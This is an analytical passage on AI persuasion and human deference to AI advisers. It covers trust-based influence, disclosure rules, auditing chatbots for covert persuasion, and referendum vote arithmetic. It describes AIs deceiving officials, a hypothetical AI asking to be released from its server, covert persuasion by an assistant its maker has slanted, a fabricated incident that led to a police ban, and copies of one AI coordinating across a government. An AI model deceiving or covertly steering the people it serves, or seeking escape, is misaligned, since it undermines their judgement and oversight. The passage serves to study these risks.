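Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, Claude wrote entire personal messages on matters that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Conversations with more potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than other conversations. If people like handing over their judgement, companies that train their models on user ratings may encourage it.

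A commenter on the essay about misaligned AIs objects that the influence it describes isn't really persuasion. They compare AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. These advisers have a fair amount of influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter would call the problem a "temptation to defer" to a competent AI, and finds it odd that the argument of an essay about persuasive AI depends so little on persuasive ability.

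The essay's writer partly agrees, but replies that the AI may not need to be that persuasive. The writer thinks human advisers have done limited damage because each reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI might advise thousands of officials and also summarise the documents they would use to check its advice.

Another commenter gives an example of people deferring to an AI when nobody was trying to persuade them. A British police force banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because an AI had made up an earlier visit by their team.

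The ceiling on persuasion depends on how much the listener already trusts the speaker's recommendations. In the prosecutor model, a rational listener who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and needs to be 90% sure before acting, will act at most 1.1% of the time, however skilled the speaker. But if an adviser has been right in 99 of 100 similar cases, the listener is about 99% confident in the next recommendation before hearing any argument for it. That is above her 90% threshold, so she will follow the recommendation every time.

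An adviser's influence can keep growing as it gets better at economics or medicine, even if its skill with words has stopped improving. So evidence that persuasion levels off doesn't show that influence does too.

An official may defer to an AI that has given him good advice on budgets, but that record gives him little reason to obey if the AI tells him to release it from its server. If officials discover a lie, the AI also loses some of the trust it needs to deceive them again. It would have to choose requests that resembled good advice, so its influence would fall well short of mind control.

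Deference also requires different defences. Asking an independent source to check important advice might help a lot, but teaching people to resist rhetoric would do little good.

### How societies push back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who thinks there is mostly an "efficient market for power". On this view, easy ways to gain power disappear as bargains do in an efficient market, because someone has already taken them. The friend also thinks people adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain. A computer can be hacked suddenly, but a society would have time to respond. The essay's counterexamples are leaders who seized power anyway.

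Recent experiments partly support the friend. The assistant that hinted about basic income put off some users. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. Clumsier attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025, news outlets reported that the chatbot Grok had begun bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

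Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that such a label made no difference to persuasion, probably because at least 98% of participants could already tell. Labels on written messages also make no difference. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its persuasive effect from 12.6 points to 6.3, though this protection may weaken as people get used to such notices.

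Warnings don't always make people harder to persuade, however. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their conspiracy beliefs. In that study the AI's success depended on facts and counterarguments, which can be just as convincing when people know the AI is trying to persuade them. We probably wouldn't want a warning that made people ignore good evidence.

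Rivals can use the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI might concentrate influence among the already powerful, but Clark also quotes their suggestion that cheap persuasion could help small charities and public defenders compete with richer opponents. Rival AIs might also expose one another's lies, but only if doing so served their goals and they had access to the relevant conversations. The essay on misaligned AIs recommends giving them that access, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government.

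*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) concludes that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. These findings are evidence against the idea that AI is already transforming mass opinion, but much weaker evidence against the few-targets argument, because one compromised official wouldn't show up in polls or election results.

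Adaptation also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong. A fraud victim notices when the money disappears and can warn others, but a politician who drops a loyal adviser because of a lie may never learn it was false.

### A few thousand votes

Mass persuasion can have large consequences even if it changes each person's views only slightly. Polskie Radio reports that in an experiment before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These effects were about four times as large as those of video ads in earlier experiments. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

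Velez and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use, and counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote in a referendum. By that measure, eight weeks of quiet hints shifted about one vote in 100, while a single open conversation shifted 21 in 100.

Imagine a referendum in which a million people would otherwise vote no by 504,000 to 496,000. Half of them use an assistant whose maker secretly favours yes. Its hints move one in 100 of these users from no to yes and don't change how the other 99% vote. That switches 5,000 votes, so yes wins by 501,000 to 499,000.

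Open conversations on the eve of the vote would need to reach far fewer people. At 21 votes per 100 conversations, about 19,000 would be enough to overturn the result. The true number would probably be higher, since people who initially opposed basic income moved only about half as far as those who initially favoured it.

The one-vote-in-100 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 votes per 100. Votes for candidates may also be harder to shift. The best estimate for late campaign contact in American general elections is one vote in 800. At that rate, contacting all one million voters would shift only 1,250 votes.

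The assistant's maker also wouldn't know the margin in advance. Suppose polls predict a tie, and the final margin typically differs from the prediction by about three points. Moving 5,000 votes changes the margin by one point, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. That could matter a great deal to someone with a stake in the result, but the votes have this effect only when the two sides are almost level. If 30% of voters supported the proposal, the same 5,000 votes would not change the result.
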